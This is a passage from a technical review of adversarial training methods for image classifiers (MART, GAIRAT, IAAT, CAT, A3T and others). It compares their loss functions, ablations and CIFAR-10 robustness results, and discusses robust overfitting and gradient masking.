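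| Change during retraining | Misclassified set | Correctly classified set |
|---|---|---|
| No attack on these images | Fell sharply | Fell slightly |
| FGSM instead of PGD | Hardly changed | Tended to fall |
| KL penalty added to the loss | Rose clearly | Rose, but by less |

Wang and colleagues concluded that misclassified samples have a large effect on robustness, and that for these samples the outer minimisation matters far more than the inner maximisation. In the experiment, robustness fell when attacks on misclassified samples stopped. Altinisik and colleagues mistakenly cite it as showing that these attacks reduce robustness.

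In the first row, leaving these images unperturbed lowered robustness so much that moving them towards their true label, as A3T does, might lower it further. But this result may not carry over to A3T, because the misclassified set stayed fixed throughout retraining. The new network presumably learned to label many of these images correctly, yet they remained unperturbed, whereas A3T returns to ordinary attacks as soon as the model labels a sample correctly. MMA, which leaves only currently misclassified samples unperturbed, scored 48.33% under twenty-step PGD in a later comparison by Wang and colleagues, against 47.55% for plain adversarial training, although MMA also varies the size of its attacks.

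FGSM is less precise than PGD, but it still uses the full perturbation budget and pushes samples in the same general direction, away from the true label. Wang and colleagues therefore tested weakening the attack on misclassified samples and removing it, but they did not test perturbations that lower the loss. Their results do not show what effect those perturbations would have had. They also measured only robust accuracy, so the experiment does not test the claim that attacks on misclassified samples reduce clean accuracy.

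### How the MART loss works

MART begins with a count of errors. Let h(x) be the label that the model gives the clean sample and h(x̂) the label it gives the attacked copy. For a correctly classified sample, the count is 1 if the attacked copy gets a wrong label and 0 otherwise. A misclassified sample can add a second error, if the attacked copy and the clean sample get different labels. Wang and colleagues reason that it may be too hard to demand the true label under attack when the model can't produce it even without one, so training should also ask for a stable prediction. The average over n samples is

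$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbf{1}[h(\hat{x}_i)\neq y_i] + \mathbf{1}[h(\hat{x}_i)\neq h(x_i)]\cdot\mathbf{1}[h(x_i)\neq y_i]\Big)$$

where **1**[·] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. These indicators jump between two values and give gradient descent nothing to follow, so MART replaces each with a smooth quantity.

Boosted cross-entropy (BCE) replaces the first indicator:

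$$\mathrm{BCE} = -\log p_y(\hat{x}) - \log\Big(1-\max_{k\neq y}p_k(\hat{x})\Big)$$

Here p<sub>k</sub> is the probability that the model gives class k. The first part is ordinary cross-entropy. The second part grows with the probability of the most likely wrong class, which pushes the model to widen the margin between that class and the true one. Wang and colleagues added the second part because attacked images need a more complicated decision boundary than clean ones.

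KL divergence between the clean and the attacked predictions replaces the second indicator:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_k p_k(x)\log\frac{p_k(x)}{p_k(\hat{x})}$$

The weight 1 − p<sub>y</sub>(x) replaces the third. It is close to 1 when the model gives the true label of the clean sample little probability, and close to 0 when the model is confident and right. A hard yes-or-no test would give training no way to act on the condition, whereas this weight changes smoothly as the prediction improves. The loss for one sample is then

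$$\ell_{\mathrm{MART}} = \mathrm{BCE} + \lambda\cdot\mathrm{KL}\cdot\big(1-p_y(x)\big)$$

with λ = 5 in the main experiments. The attack itself is the same as in plain adversarial training.

The following numbers are invented to show how the terms combine. Both samples have three possible classes, with the true class listed first.

| | Confident sample | Misclassified sample |
|---|---|---|
| Clean probabilities | 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 | 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 |
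| Probabilities under attack | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 |
| Boosted cross-entropy | 0.51 + 0.36 = 0.87 | 2.30 + 1.61 = 3.91 |
| KL divergence | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Weight, 1 − p<sub>y</sub>(x) | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Penalty, λ = 5 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Total loss | 0.98 | 4.46 |

The attack shifts the confident sample's probabilities more, but the weight makes the misclassified sample's penalty nearly five times as large. The penalty is still only about 12% of the loss in both columns. Most of the extra loss on the misclassified sample comes from boosted cross-entropy on an image that the attack has pushed away from its true label, the kind of image A3T avoids creating.

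### What the ablations found

Wang and colleagues tested the parts of the loss by removing or replacing them, using a ResNet-18 (a common mid-sized image network) on CIFAR-10. They trained for 100 epochs and cut the learning rate at epochs 75 and 90. Removing the weight, the KL term or both reduced robust accuracy substantially. The weight helped throughout training, while the KL term helped mainly after epoch 80, when it reduced the late decline in robust accuracy.

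Ordinary cross-entropy gave lower robust accuracy than boosted cross-entropy throughout training, and using boosted cross-entropy on clean images led to severe overfitting late in training. Changing the attack to maximise KL divergence instead of cross-entropy brought no benefit.

In another test, Wang and colleagues applied the weighted penalty to none, half, three quarters or all of the training images, chosen at random. Robust accuracy rose with the share of images, and they took this as support for treating misclassified samples differently. But the test only shows that applying the penalty to more images helps, because a random selection contains about the same proportion of misclassified images whatever its size. The comparison with an unweighted KL term is better evidence for the weight, though the weight also changes the overall strength of the penalty.

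MART's effect on robust overfitting varies with the attack. On a larger network, its robust accuracy under twenty-step PGD fell by 1.2 points between the best and the last checkpoint, compared with 3.4 points for plain adversarial training. Under 100-step PGD, MART fell by 2.8 points and plain adversarial training by 2.5. When Altinisik and colleagues ran MART with ordinary cross-entropy, it lost 4 points under twenty-step PGD even with the KL term. The KL term may slow robust overfitting in some settings, but it does not reliably prevent it.

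### Whether the penalty reinforces wrong predictions

Altinisik and colleagues raise the same objection to MART as to TRADES: the KL term reinforces wrong predictions, which should harm generalisation.

The error count that MART starts from supports them. An exact attack on a misclassified sample always ends at an image the model misclassifies, because the clean sample is already one, so the first indicator stays at 1. As long as the clean prediction remains wrong, the model can lower the count only by giving the attacked copy the same wrong label as the clean sample.

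The smooth loss behaves differently, as its gradients for the misclassified sample in the table show. On the attacked copy, the KL term pulls the probability of the true class from 0.10 back towards its clean value of 0.30, so it pushes in the same direction as boosted cross-entropy. The same happens whenever an attack makes the true class less likely. With more than two classes, the attack may also shift probability from the wrongly predicted class to a third one, and the KL term then pulls the wrongly predicted class back up as well.

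The objection is stronger for the clean sample. If gradients flow through both predictions, as the formula implies, the KL term also pulls the clean prediction towards the attacked one. In the example, this pushes the true class's score on the clean sample down with a gradient of 0.99. The weight pushes the score up with a gradient of only 0.16, because the penalty shrinks as the clean prediction improves. Unlike TRADES, MART has no separate cross-entropy term on clean samples to offset the remaining downward push. But the model uses the same parameters for both images, so the stronger upward push on the attacked copy, 2.0 in total, may well raise the true class's score on the clean one too.

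MART's ablations address only part of the objection. They contradict the idea that the KL term causes robust overfitting, since robust accuracy declined more without it. But they don't report clean accuracy, which Altinisik and colleagues expect the term to harm. In Wang and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 comparison, clean accuracy was 84.44% for plain adversarial training, 83.07% for MART and 82.90% for TRADES. A loss of about 1.5 points in both methods with a KL term would fit the objection. However, Dynamic, which gradually makes the training attacks more exact and has no KL term, also scored below plain adversarial training, at 83.33%.

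Elsewhere in their paper, Altinisik and colleagues describe the same penalty as useful because it surrounds a misclassified sample with copies carrying the wrong label. These copies offset the hard copies that ordinary attacks create and prevent worse overfitting. The two descriptions are compatible if the penalty is harmful by itself but limits the damage from attacks on the true label. If so, adding the penalty to A3T should make A3T worse, which Altinisik and colleagues predict, but they do not report a test.

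### Weighting samples by how easily an attack succeeds

MART changes the weight of a penalty. GAIRAT, which Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, proposed, changes the weight of the adversarial loss itself. It counts the PGD steps κ needed to make the model mislabel a sample, as a rough measure of the sample's distance from the decision boundary. A misclassified sample needs none, so κ = 0. If all K steps fail, κ = K. In the main experiments, the weight was

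$$w = \frac{1+\tanh\big(5(1-2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}$$

rescaled within each batch. With K = 10, this gives almost 1 for a misclassified sample, 0.5 for one that needs five steps, and 0.00005 for one that resists all ten. The misclassified sample counts about 22,000 times as much as the most resistant one.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues argue that misclassified samples need more weight because networks have limited capacity. Adversarial training must keep predictions stable in a region around every sample, and even large networks hardly reached zero error on attacked training images within 100 epochs. Late in training, most samples resist the attack. The researchers argue that robust overfitting occurs because these samples then dominate the network's updates, leaving the vulnerable ones too little influence. The number of resistant samples jumped when robust overfitting began, but the learning rate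 dropped at the same epoch, so the timing doesn't show which change caused the overfitting.

GAIRAT and A3T treat misclassified samples in opposite ways. GAIRAT keeps the attack on the true label and gives these samples more weight, while A3T replaces the attack with an easier perturbation. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, who proposed GAIRAT, acknowledge that a sample far on the wrong side of the boundary could be an outlier that training should discard, but they still give all misclassified samples a large weight.

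GAIRAT weighted all samples equally for the first half of the run, because distances from a poorly trained decision boundary are not very informative. The table gives median accuracies in per cent over five runs on CIFAR-10. PGD+ takes 40 steps from each of five random starting points.

| Method and checkpoint | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, best | 86.92 | 51.96 | 51.28 |
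| GAIRAT, best | 85.75 | 57.81 | 55.61 |
| Plain, last | 86.62 | 46.73 | 46.08 |
| GAIRAT, last | 85.49 | 53.76 | 50.32 |

GAIRAT was ahead by 4 to 7 points under both attacks, but the evidence that it reduced robust overfitting was weaker. Between the best and the last checkpoint, it lost 4.1 points under twenty-step PGD, while plain training lost 5.2. Under PGD+, GAIRAT lost 5.3 points and plain training lost 5.2.

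They also replaced MART's weight on the KL term with their own and found little difference. Given how much MART lost without any weight, this suggests the exact choice of weight matters less than having one.

### GAIRAT and MART under stronger attacks

Most of GAIRAT's lead came from the choice of attack. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues themselves report that the Carlini-Wagner attack, which compares class scores directly instead of using cross-entropy, reduced the accuracy of both GAIRAT and plain adversarial training to about 40% on a ResNet-18. They attribute this to a mismatch between the attacks used in training and testing, and acknowledge that GAIRAT does not defend equally well against all attacks.

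In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) made a small change to PGD. They multiplied the model's output scores by 10 while computing the attack, then tested the resulting images on the unaltered model. GAIRAT's accuracy fell from 53.76% to 43.89% under twenty-step PGD and to 43.27% under PGD+. The same change weakened the attacks against plain adversarial training, whose lowest accuracy remained 46.08%, so GAIRAT was less robust than the method it was meant to improve.

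Hitaj and colleagues attribute the result to gradient masking, in which a model's gradients point the attack in the wrong direction or give it too little information to find nearby adversarial examples that do exist. Scaling the scores may also have changed the attack's direction. When a model spreads its probability over several wrong classes, an attack using cross-entropy moves the input towards all of them at once. Multiplying the scores by 10 directs the attack mainly towards the wrong class with the highest score.

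They did not run AutoAttack. Yang, Kong and Kim used it in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* to compare GAIRAT and MART with their own method, ARoW, on CIFAR-10 (accuracies in per cent).

| Method | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 87.02 | 57.50 | 53.98 |
| TRADES | 85.86 | 56.79 | 54.31 |
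| MART | 83.17 | 57.84 | 51.84 |
| GAIRAT | 85.44 | 67.27 | 46.41 |
| ARoW | 87.65 | 58.38 | 55.15 |

GAIRAT fell from first place to last when AutoAttack replaced PGD in the evaluation. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, reduced its accuracy to 55.19%, well below its accuracy under gradient-based PGD. This is strong evidence of gradient masking, because an attack that uses less information about the model should not be more effective.

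The case against MART is weaker. It scored 56.30% under AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack but 51.87% under the version that rescaling cannot affect, and Yang and colleagues take the difference as a sign of gradient masking. But Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, was less effective than either, leaving MART at 58.59%. Wang and colleagues had also found that a gradient-free attack did no better than PGD. MART did worse than plain adversarial training under AutoAttack only on CIFAR-10, and beat it on the other three datasets by 0.7 to 2.3 points. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues also used a smaller penalty on large weights for MART than for the other methods, because MART performed poorly with the common setting.

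MART's lead with extra data also disappeared under AutoAttack. Using 500,000 additional unlabelled images, Wang and colleagues measured 65.04% robust accuracy for MART under twenty-step PGD, against 63.10% for RST, which applies the TRADES loss to the same images. On the AutoAttack leaderboard, a MART model with the same architecture and extra images scored 56.29%, below RST's 59.53%.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues added their weighting to RST and reached 59.64% under AutoAttack, only 0.1 points more than RST alone. For this result, they trained on images from both PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, with weight w on the PGD penalty and 1 − w on the Carlini-Wagner penalty. Every sample therefore had the same total weight. The weighting set the balance between the two attacks for each sample, but no longer gave vulnerable samples more weight overall.

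### Weighting by robustness instead of correctness

ARoW gives more weight to samples that the model gets wrong under attack, whether or not it labels the clean version correctly. Its loss combines cross-entropy on clean images with

$$2\lambda\cdot\mathrm{KL}\cdot\big(1-p_y(\hat{x})\big)$$

where the weight depends on the attacked copy instead of the clean sample. Suppose the true label has a probability of 0.95 on a clean image and 0.20 under attack. MART gives this sample a weight of 0.05, because the clean prediction is good. ARoW gives it 0.80. Misclassified samples get a large weight under both rules, but ARoW also includes the correctly labelled samples on which an attack succeeds.

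Yang and colleagues derived the weight from the split of robust error into clean error and boundary error. A sample adds to the boundary error only if the attack makes the model predict a wrong label, in which case the model gives the true label a probability of at most one half.

ARoW also softens the labels slightly, setting the target for the true class a little below 1. Without this softening, its loss differs from the TRADES loss only in the weight, so comparing the two isolates the weight's effect. At a matching penalty strength, the weight raised AutoAttack accuracy from 54.31% to 55.01% and clean accuracy from 85.86% to 86.83%. Weighting can therefore help under a strong attack, but the gain is much smaller than the PGD results for MART and GAIRAT suggested.

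Yang and colleagues also tested the reverse of MART's rule. They weighted samples by p<sub>y</sub>(x), which favours confident, correct predictions, because only samples that the model labels correctly can add to the boundary error. Their proof assumes that the true label of a correctly classified sample has a probability above one half. This can fail with more than two classes, where the most likely label may have a probability of only 0.4, so the bound they state does not follow for CIFAR-10.

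The method with the reversed weight nevertheless reached 88.53% clean accuracy, against 83.17% for MART. Its robust accuracy was higher under three of AutoAttack's four attacks and nearly equal under the fourth. This doesn't show that MART is wrong to give misclassified samples more weight, because the new method also computed its main loss on clean images, whereas MART computes it on attacked ones.

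Robustness improved on the kinds of images that were given more weight in training. Yang and colleagues grouped the test images by the probability a plain adversarially trained model gave the true label. Among images above 0.7, the number classified correctly under AutoAttack rose from 4,958 with MART to 5,072. Among those between 0.3 and 0.5, it fell from 78 to 59. Robust accuracy counts every image equally, so a small relative gain on the many easy images outweighed a large relative loss on the few hard ones.

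## The claim that attacks should be fitted to each sample

MART and GAIRAT change how much each sample counts in training, but they attack every sample within the same perturbation budget. Other researchers think the shared budget is the mistake. A budget of 8/255 may be too large for a classifier to be both accurate and stable on samples near the decision boundary, and too small for samples far from it.

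Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, illustrate this with a CIFAR-10 photograph of a bird. A perturbation within the usual budget makes it look like a deer. A model that learns to answer "bird" everywhere within the budget will mislabel real deer that resemble the altered image. They call this poor generalisation, but it is not overfitting in the ordinary sense, because more training data would not remove the conflict. Zhang and colleagues' example with alternating intervals works in the same way. The evidence for such overlaps is a selection of images, so it does not show how common they are.

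### Training at each sample's own margin

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, replace the fixed budget with the sample's margin, which is the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the model give a wrong label. A misclassified sample has a margin of zero. Their method, Max-Margin Adversarial (MMA) training, minimises

$$\sum_{i \in S^+} \max\big(0,\; d_{\max} - d_\theta(x_i, y_i)\big) \;+\; \beta \sum_{j \in S^-} \ell(f_\theta(x_j), y_j)$$

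where S⁺ contains the correctly classified samples, S⁻ the misclassified ones, and d<sub>θ</sub> is the margin. The first sum widens each margin until it reaches d<sub>max</sub>. The second is standard training on unperturbed samples, and β sets its weight.

Margins are hard to optimise because the nearest point on the decision boundary moves whenever the weights change. Ding and colleagues prove that lowering the loss at that point widens the margin if the step size is suitable. For each correctly classified sample, MMA therefore runs PGD to find a direction, then uses bisection to find the point along it where the prediction changes. It trains on that point with the true label, and skips samples whose margin already exceeds d<sub>max</sub>.

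The same analysis gives a reason to distrust large fixed budgets. Adversarial training raises a lower bound on a sample's margin when the budget is smaller than that margin, but when the budget is larger, it raises only an upper bound, and the margin need not grow.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Ding and colleagues report that MMA matched the best plain adversarially trained models over a range of attack sizes, without careful tuning of the budget. At the single budget of 8/255, Altinisik and colleagues list MMA below plain adversarial training in both clean accuracy (84.36% against 87.14%) and AutoAttack accuracy (41.44% against 44.04%), but the MMA model in that comparison was a much smaller network.

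### Budgets that change during training

Instance adaptive adversarial training (IAAT), the method that Balaji and colleagues propose, finds each budget by trial and stores it between epochs. Training starts with the usual fixed budget of 8 (out of 255). Without this warm-up of five or ten epochs, the random predictions of an untrained network would quickly shrink every budget. After that, IAAT updates each sample's budget once per epoch:

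1. Attack the sample with a budget 1.9 above the stored one. If the model still predicts the true label, aim for the larger budget.
2. If the model fails, attack with the stored budget. If the model withstands this attack, keep the budget.
3. If the model fails again, aim for a budget 1.9 below the stored one.
4. Move the stored budget one tenth of the way to the new aim, so that it changes by at most 0.19.

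The table follows one sample after a ten-epoch warm-up. The third column is invented, and the rest follows from the rule.

| Epoch | Stored budget | Largest attack the model withstands | Result of the trials | New budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 8.00 | 10.5 | Withstands 9.90 | 8.19 |
| 12 | 8.19 | 10.5 | Withstands 10.09 | 8.38 |
| 13 | 8.38 | 9.0 | Fails at 10.28, withstands 8.38 | 8.38 |
| 14 | 8.38 | 7.5 | Fails at 10.28 and 8.38 | 8.19 |
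| 15 | 8.19 | 7.5 | Fails at 10.09 and 8.19 | 8.00 |

The small steps smooth out chance results, but they also make the budget lag behind the model. In epoch 14, IAAT still trains on an attack of size 8.19, although the model can withstand only 7.5. If the model misclassifies the clean sample, IAAT trains on it without perturbing it, as MMA does.

IAAT's average budget settled at about 11, above the usual 8, so the method does not simply weaken the attacks. The next table gives Balaji and colleagues' results in per cent, measured with 1,000-step PGD and a test budget of 8, or 16 on ImageNet.

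| Data and network | Clean, plain | Clean, IAAT | Robust, plain | Robust, IAAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 83.20 | 87.26 | 42.36 | 41.16 |
| CIFAR-10, wide network | 86.85 | 91.34 | 44.84 | 46.54 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 55.11 | 63.90 | 19.91 | 17.11 |
| CIFAR-100, wide network | 59.58 | 68.80 | 25.49 | 24.36 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 50.99 | 62.71 | 35.82 | 22.72 |

(Other tables in the same paper put the wide network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 90.67%.)

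A smaller fixed budget also raises clean accuracy and lowers robustness, so a fair test compares IAAT with plain models trained at several budgets. Balaji and colleagues trained such models at every whole-number budget from 1 to 8, and IAAT offered a better combination of clean and robust accuracy than any of them. The trade-off was less favourable on ImageNet, where IAAT lost 13 points against attacks of size 16 but gained 5.5 at size 8 and 10.6 at size 4. The gains are in clean accuracy and against small attacks, and with one robust score per model, the results give no information about robust overfitting.

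### Fitting the label as well as the budget

Customized Adversarial Training (CAT), from Cheng, Lei and colleagues (2020), uses a rule that takes less computation. Every sample starts with a stored budget of zero. In each epoch, CAT attacks the sample with a budget about 1.3 higher than the stored one. It stores the higher budget if the attack fails, up to a maximum of 8, and otherwise keeps the old one. The weight update uses the same attacked sample, so choosing the budget adds almost no computation.

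Under this rule, a sample's budget never shrinks. The sample in the IAAT example could have reached the maximum of 8 after seven epochs and would have stayed there when the model became less robust around it. If the model learns a sample and later misclassifies it, CAT keeps attacking it at the budget it reached earlier. Altinisik and colleagues describe MMA, IAAT and CAT as attacking only correctly classified samples, but CAT's published algorithm does not exempt misclassified ones.

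CAT also softens the label. Cheng and colleagues argue that a sample moved exactly onto the boundary between two classes should get a probability of one half for each, not a target of 1 for its original class. Their training target is

$$\tilde{y}_i = (1 - c\,\varepsilon_i)\,y_i + c\,\varepsilon_i\,u$$

where u is a random set of class probabilities, c = 10, and the budget ε<sub>i</sub> is on a scale from 0 to 1. At a budget of 8/255, the random part has a weight of 0.31. With ten classes, the true class then has an average target of 0.72. A sample with a budget of zero keeps its original label.

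In one of their preliminary experiments, they trained a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10 with fixed budgets of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, then attacked all three models with a budget of 0.01. Robust training accuracy was above 99% each time, but robust test accuracy fell from 69.79% to 69.06% and then 66.04% as the training budget grew. The larger budget widened the generalisation gap on attacked inputs by about three points. Wei and colleagues likewise found that robust overfitting becomes more severe as the budget grows.

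Fitting the attack budget to each sample may not be enough to improve robustness. In Cheng and colleagues' ablation, neither sample-specific budgets nor softened labels significantly improved robust accuracy alone, but using both did.

CAT's main result does not hold up. Cheng and colleagues reported 93.48% clean accuracy and 73.38% under twenty-step PGD for a wide network on CIFAR-10, against 87.30% and 52.68% for plain adversarial training. The Carlini-Wagner attack already reduced CAT's robust accuracy to 61.88%. Altinisik and colleagues examined the public code and concluded that Cheng and colleagues had mistakenly measured robust accuracy on training data. Their own run gave 86.16% clean accuracy and 55.79% under AutoAttack, which is still competitive for robustness.

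### Moving mislabelled samples towards their given label

MMA and IAAT stop attacking a sample once the model misclassifies it. Zhou, Yang and Wu (2023), in *Combining Adversaries with Anti-adversaries in Training*, go further and use loss-lowering perturbations, which turn a sample into what they call an anti-adversary:

$$x_{\text{anti}} = x + \arg\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)$$

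They cite a 2021 precedent in which Zhu and colleagues gave suspected mislabelled samples a new label before computing the attack. With two classes, attacking the new label moves the sample towards the class of its original label, and A3T moves misclassified samples in the same direction.

Zhou and colleagues analyse a linear classifier for two classes whose samples are normally distributed around opposite points. In their first case, one class is more spread out and therefore harder to classify. Attacking both classes equally widens the gap between their error rates. Giving the harder class a larger attack budget moves the boundary towards the easier class and narrows the gap. Perturbing the easier class to lower its loss has the same effect, so combining the two methods requires smaller budgets. In the second case, the classes differ in size, and the same results hold with the smaller class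 as the harder one.

The third case is mislabelled samples. Zhou and colleagues conclude that attacking them harms the balance between the classes and the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. They also conclude that perturbations that lower the loss can correct this.

A small calculation, which is not in their paper, shows how. Two classes lie on a line, centred at −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 1. Half the samples are labelled −1 and half +1, but one fifth of those labelled −1 belong to class +1. The attack budget is 0.3.

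- If training attacks every sample, the correctly labelled +1 samples move from around 1 to around 0.7, while the mislabelled ones move to around 1.3. The boundary with the fewest errors on these perturbed samples is at −0.08. On clean data, the error is 17.9% for class −1 and 14.0% for class +1.
- If training moves the mislabelled samples towards their given label instead, they also land around 0.7. There they cancel out an equal number of correctly labelled samples, and what remains is symmetrical. The boundary returns to 0, and both classes have an error of 15.9%.

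The average error barely changes, so almost all of the benefit in this example is better balance between the classes. A larger loss-lowering perturbation would put class +1 at a disadvantage instead.

This argument only partly supports A3T. A good model's prediction will often differ from a wrong label, and A3T then makes the sample easier to fit, as recommended for the third case. But A3T does the same to correctly labelled samples that the model has not yet learned, and the theory of noisy labels gives no reason to stop attacking those samples.

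Zhou and colleagues' own method, CAAT, fits the perturbation to each sample, so two misclassified samples can be treated differently. A small second network takes six measurements for each sample, including its loss, its margin and the frequency of its class, and outputs how much weight to give an attacked copy and a loss-lowered copy. This network is trained on 300 correctly labelled images per class. On CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels, it assigned loss-lowering perturbations to most of the mislabelled samples and gave them the largest budgets, as the theory suggests.

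The accuracy results are harder to believe. The table shows accuracies in per cent, converted from Zhou and colleagues' error rates, for a mid-sized network and a ten-step attack. The CAAT rows are for the version with class-specific budgets.

| Training labels and method | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels, plain adversarial training | 84.5 | 43.6 |
| Original labels, CAAT | 86.1 | 70.7 |
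| 20% flipped, plain adversarial training | 84.4 | 47.2 |
| 20% flipped, CAAT | 85.3 | 70.6 |

In the ablation, varying the budgets without perturbations that lower the loss gave 48.1% robust accuracy, so the easier samples account for most of the improvement. A gain of more than 20 points from making training samples easier needs to be checked with stronger attacks, but the main comparison does not include AutoAttack. GAIRAT's much smaller lead under PGD disappeared under AutoAttack. In the noise experiment, plain adversarial training was more robust with flipped labels than with the original ones, so there was no measured damage from noise for CAAT to repair. The figure for the original labels comes from an earlier paper, which may explain the difference.

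### Using an easier copy as a reference

Dong, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, in *The Enemy of My Enemy is My Friend*, use loss-lowering perturbations for another purpose. They share Altinisik and colleagues' objection that TRADES and MART reinforce wrong predictions, and their remedy is to stop using the clean prediction as the reference. They perturb the clean sample to make its true label more likely, call the result an inverse adversarial example, and pull the attacked prediction towards the prediction on that copy:

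$$\ell = \mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(\hat{x}), y\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p \,\|\, f_\theta(\hat{x})\big)$$

Here CE is cross-entropy, x̂ is the attacked sample, and p is the prediction on the inverse copy. Later in training, p becomes a running average of this prediction over epochs. The attack has a budget of 8/255, and the inverse perturbation has a budget of 4/255.

Dong and colleagues attack every sample on its true label, including the misclassified ones, and compute the main loss on the result. They use the inverse copy only as a target, so they keep the hard samples but change what the model should predict for them. A3T instead replaces the attacked copy of a misclassified sample with an easier one, which removes the hard samples that its proponents blame for overfitting. The model may still mislabel even the inverse copy of a badly misclassified sample, so Dong and colleagues'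 target is better than the one in TRADES but not always right.

Computing an inverse copy for each sample would be slow, so the main version, UIAT, keeps one shared perturbation per class and updates it with a single gradient step per batch. On a ResNet-18, UIAT reached 85.01% clean and 49.11% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 83.80% and 47.68% for plain adversarial training. The gains were larger on CIFAR-100, where UIAT reached 59.55% and 25.73%, compared with 57.39% and 23.18%. TRADES remained more robust to attacks larger than 8/255.

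Over 200 epochs, a version of UIAT that computes the reference predictions in one epoch and then reuses them also largely avoided the late fall in robust accuracy that marks robust overfitting. Dong and colleagues suggest that this is because the method guides misclassified samples towards their true class. But reusing an earlier model's predictions also gives every sample a stable, softened target, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. A3T treats misclassified samples differently without softening any targets, and Altinisik and colleagues still observed robust overfitting with it.

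### How A3T+ combines these changes

Altinisik and colleagues regard sample-specific budgets and softened labels as compatible with A3T, and join all three in A3T+. The budgets and labels come from CAT. All budgets start at zero, and each training step then runs as follows:

1. Record the label ŷ that the model predicts for the clean sample, and soften it according to the sample's stored budget.
2. Raise the budget by a fixed increment and add a small random perturbation.
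3. Take several PGD steps that raise the loss on the softened predicted label, staying within the new budget.
4. Compare the model's prediction for the perturbed sample with the true label y. If they differ, undo the increase in the budget.
5. Cap the budget at its maximum, soften the true label accordingly, and update the weights on the perturbed sample.

(The listings for CAT and A3T+ both give the random part of the softened label the weight 1 − cε, an apparent misprint for cε. The two parts would otherwise add up to more than 1.)

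Under the test in step 4, the budget of a correctly classified sample grows when the model withstands an attack, while that of a misclassified sample grows when the perturbation has corrected the mistake. A sample that starts far on the wrong side of the decision boundary never passes the test, so its budget stays at zero and A3T+ moves it by at most one increment. In practice, this is close to what MMA does, which is to leave the sample unperturbed.

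A sample just across the decision boundary is easier to correct, and its budget can keep growing while the model misclassifies it. Once the model learns the sample, A3T+ attacks it with that same budget. The budget then reflects how far the method could help the sample, not how strong an attack the model can withstand around that sample.

A3T+ reached 87.80% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, 1.2 points below A3T, but its AutoAttack accuracy was 3.5 points higher at 55.59%. The comparison with CAT is more informative because the two methods differ mainly in the label that the attack uses. A3T+ had 1.6 points higher clean accuracy than CAT and 0.2 points lower accuracy under AutoAttack.

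### Attack, leave alone or help

The methods disagree most about samples that the model already gets wrong.

| Method | What happens to a misclassified sample | Target in training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | Attacked at the full budget | True label |
| MART | Attacked at the full budget | True label, plus a heavily weighted pull towards the clean prediction |
| MMA and IAAT | Left unperturbed | True label |
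| CAT | Attacked at its stored budget plus one increment | Softened true label |
| CAAT | Attacked, moved towards its given label, or a mixture | Given label, plus a pull between the clean and attacked predictions |
| UIAT | Attacked at the full budget | True label, plus the prediction on an easier copy |
| A3T | Moved away from the predicted label at the full budget | True label |
| A3T+ | Moved away from the predicted label within its own budget | Softened true label |

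Leaving a misclassified sample unperturbed already removes the attack that Altinisik and colleagues blame for overfitting, so the case for A3T depends on evidence that perturbing the sample to lower its loss works better. They report that A3T generalised no better when the perturbed sample had about the same loss as the original, and worked best when the loss fell by about as much as the budget allowed, but they give no figures for this test. IAAT, which leaves these samples unperturbed, also raised clean accuracy by more than four points on CIFAR-10, but it changed the budgets of all the other samples too.

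## The claim that memorising hard samples and unsuitable labels is the cause

A3T and MART single out samples that the model currently gets wrong. Another explanation of robust overfitting is that the network memorises ambiguous training images, which an attack makes even more ambiguous. Late in training, the network fits these images by memorising individual details that do not carry over to new ones. On this view, it should have left them unfitted or fitted them with less confidence.

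### Fitting attacked images with random labels

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, tested how much a network can memorise under attack. They trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, giving every training image a random label so that the network could fit the labels only by memorising them.

Without regularisation, TRADES fitted the random labels almost perfectly, reaching 99.80% accuracy on clean training images and 99.55% on attacked ones. Test accuracy was 9.79% on clean images and 0.15% on attacked ones, as expected from labels that carry no information. With the true labels, robust training accuracy was nearly the same, at 99.65%, but robust test accuracy was 37.47%. High robust training accuracy therefore does not show that a network has learned anything general.

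Dong, Xu and colleagues add that common regularisers did not significantly affect this ability, but their figures are less clear. Combining data augmentation with a penalty on large weights, both common in adversarial training, cut robust training accuracy on random labels to 69.62%.

Plain adversarial training failed to fit the random labels at all. TRADES has a loss term for clean images, which dominates early on, so the network memorises the clean images first and the attacked ones later. Plain adversarial training has no such term, and its attack changes with every weight update. Let J be the loss on the attacked sample and ℓ the loss on the clean one. If perturbing a sample changes the gradient of ℓ by at most K per unit of perturbation, then for any two sets of weights

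$$\|\nabla J(\theta_1)-\nabla J(\theta_2)\| \le \|\nabla \ell(\theta_1)-\nabla \ell(\theta_2)\| + 2\varepsilon K$$

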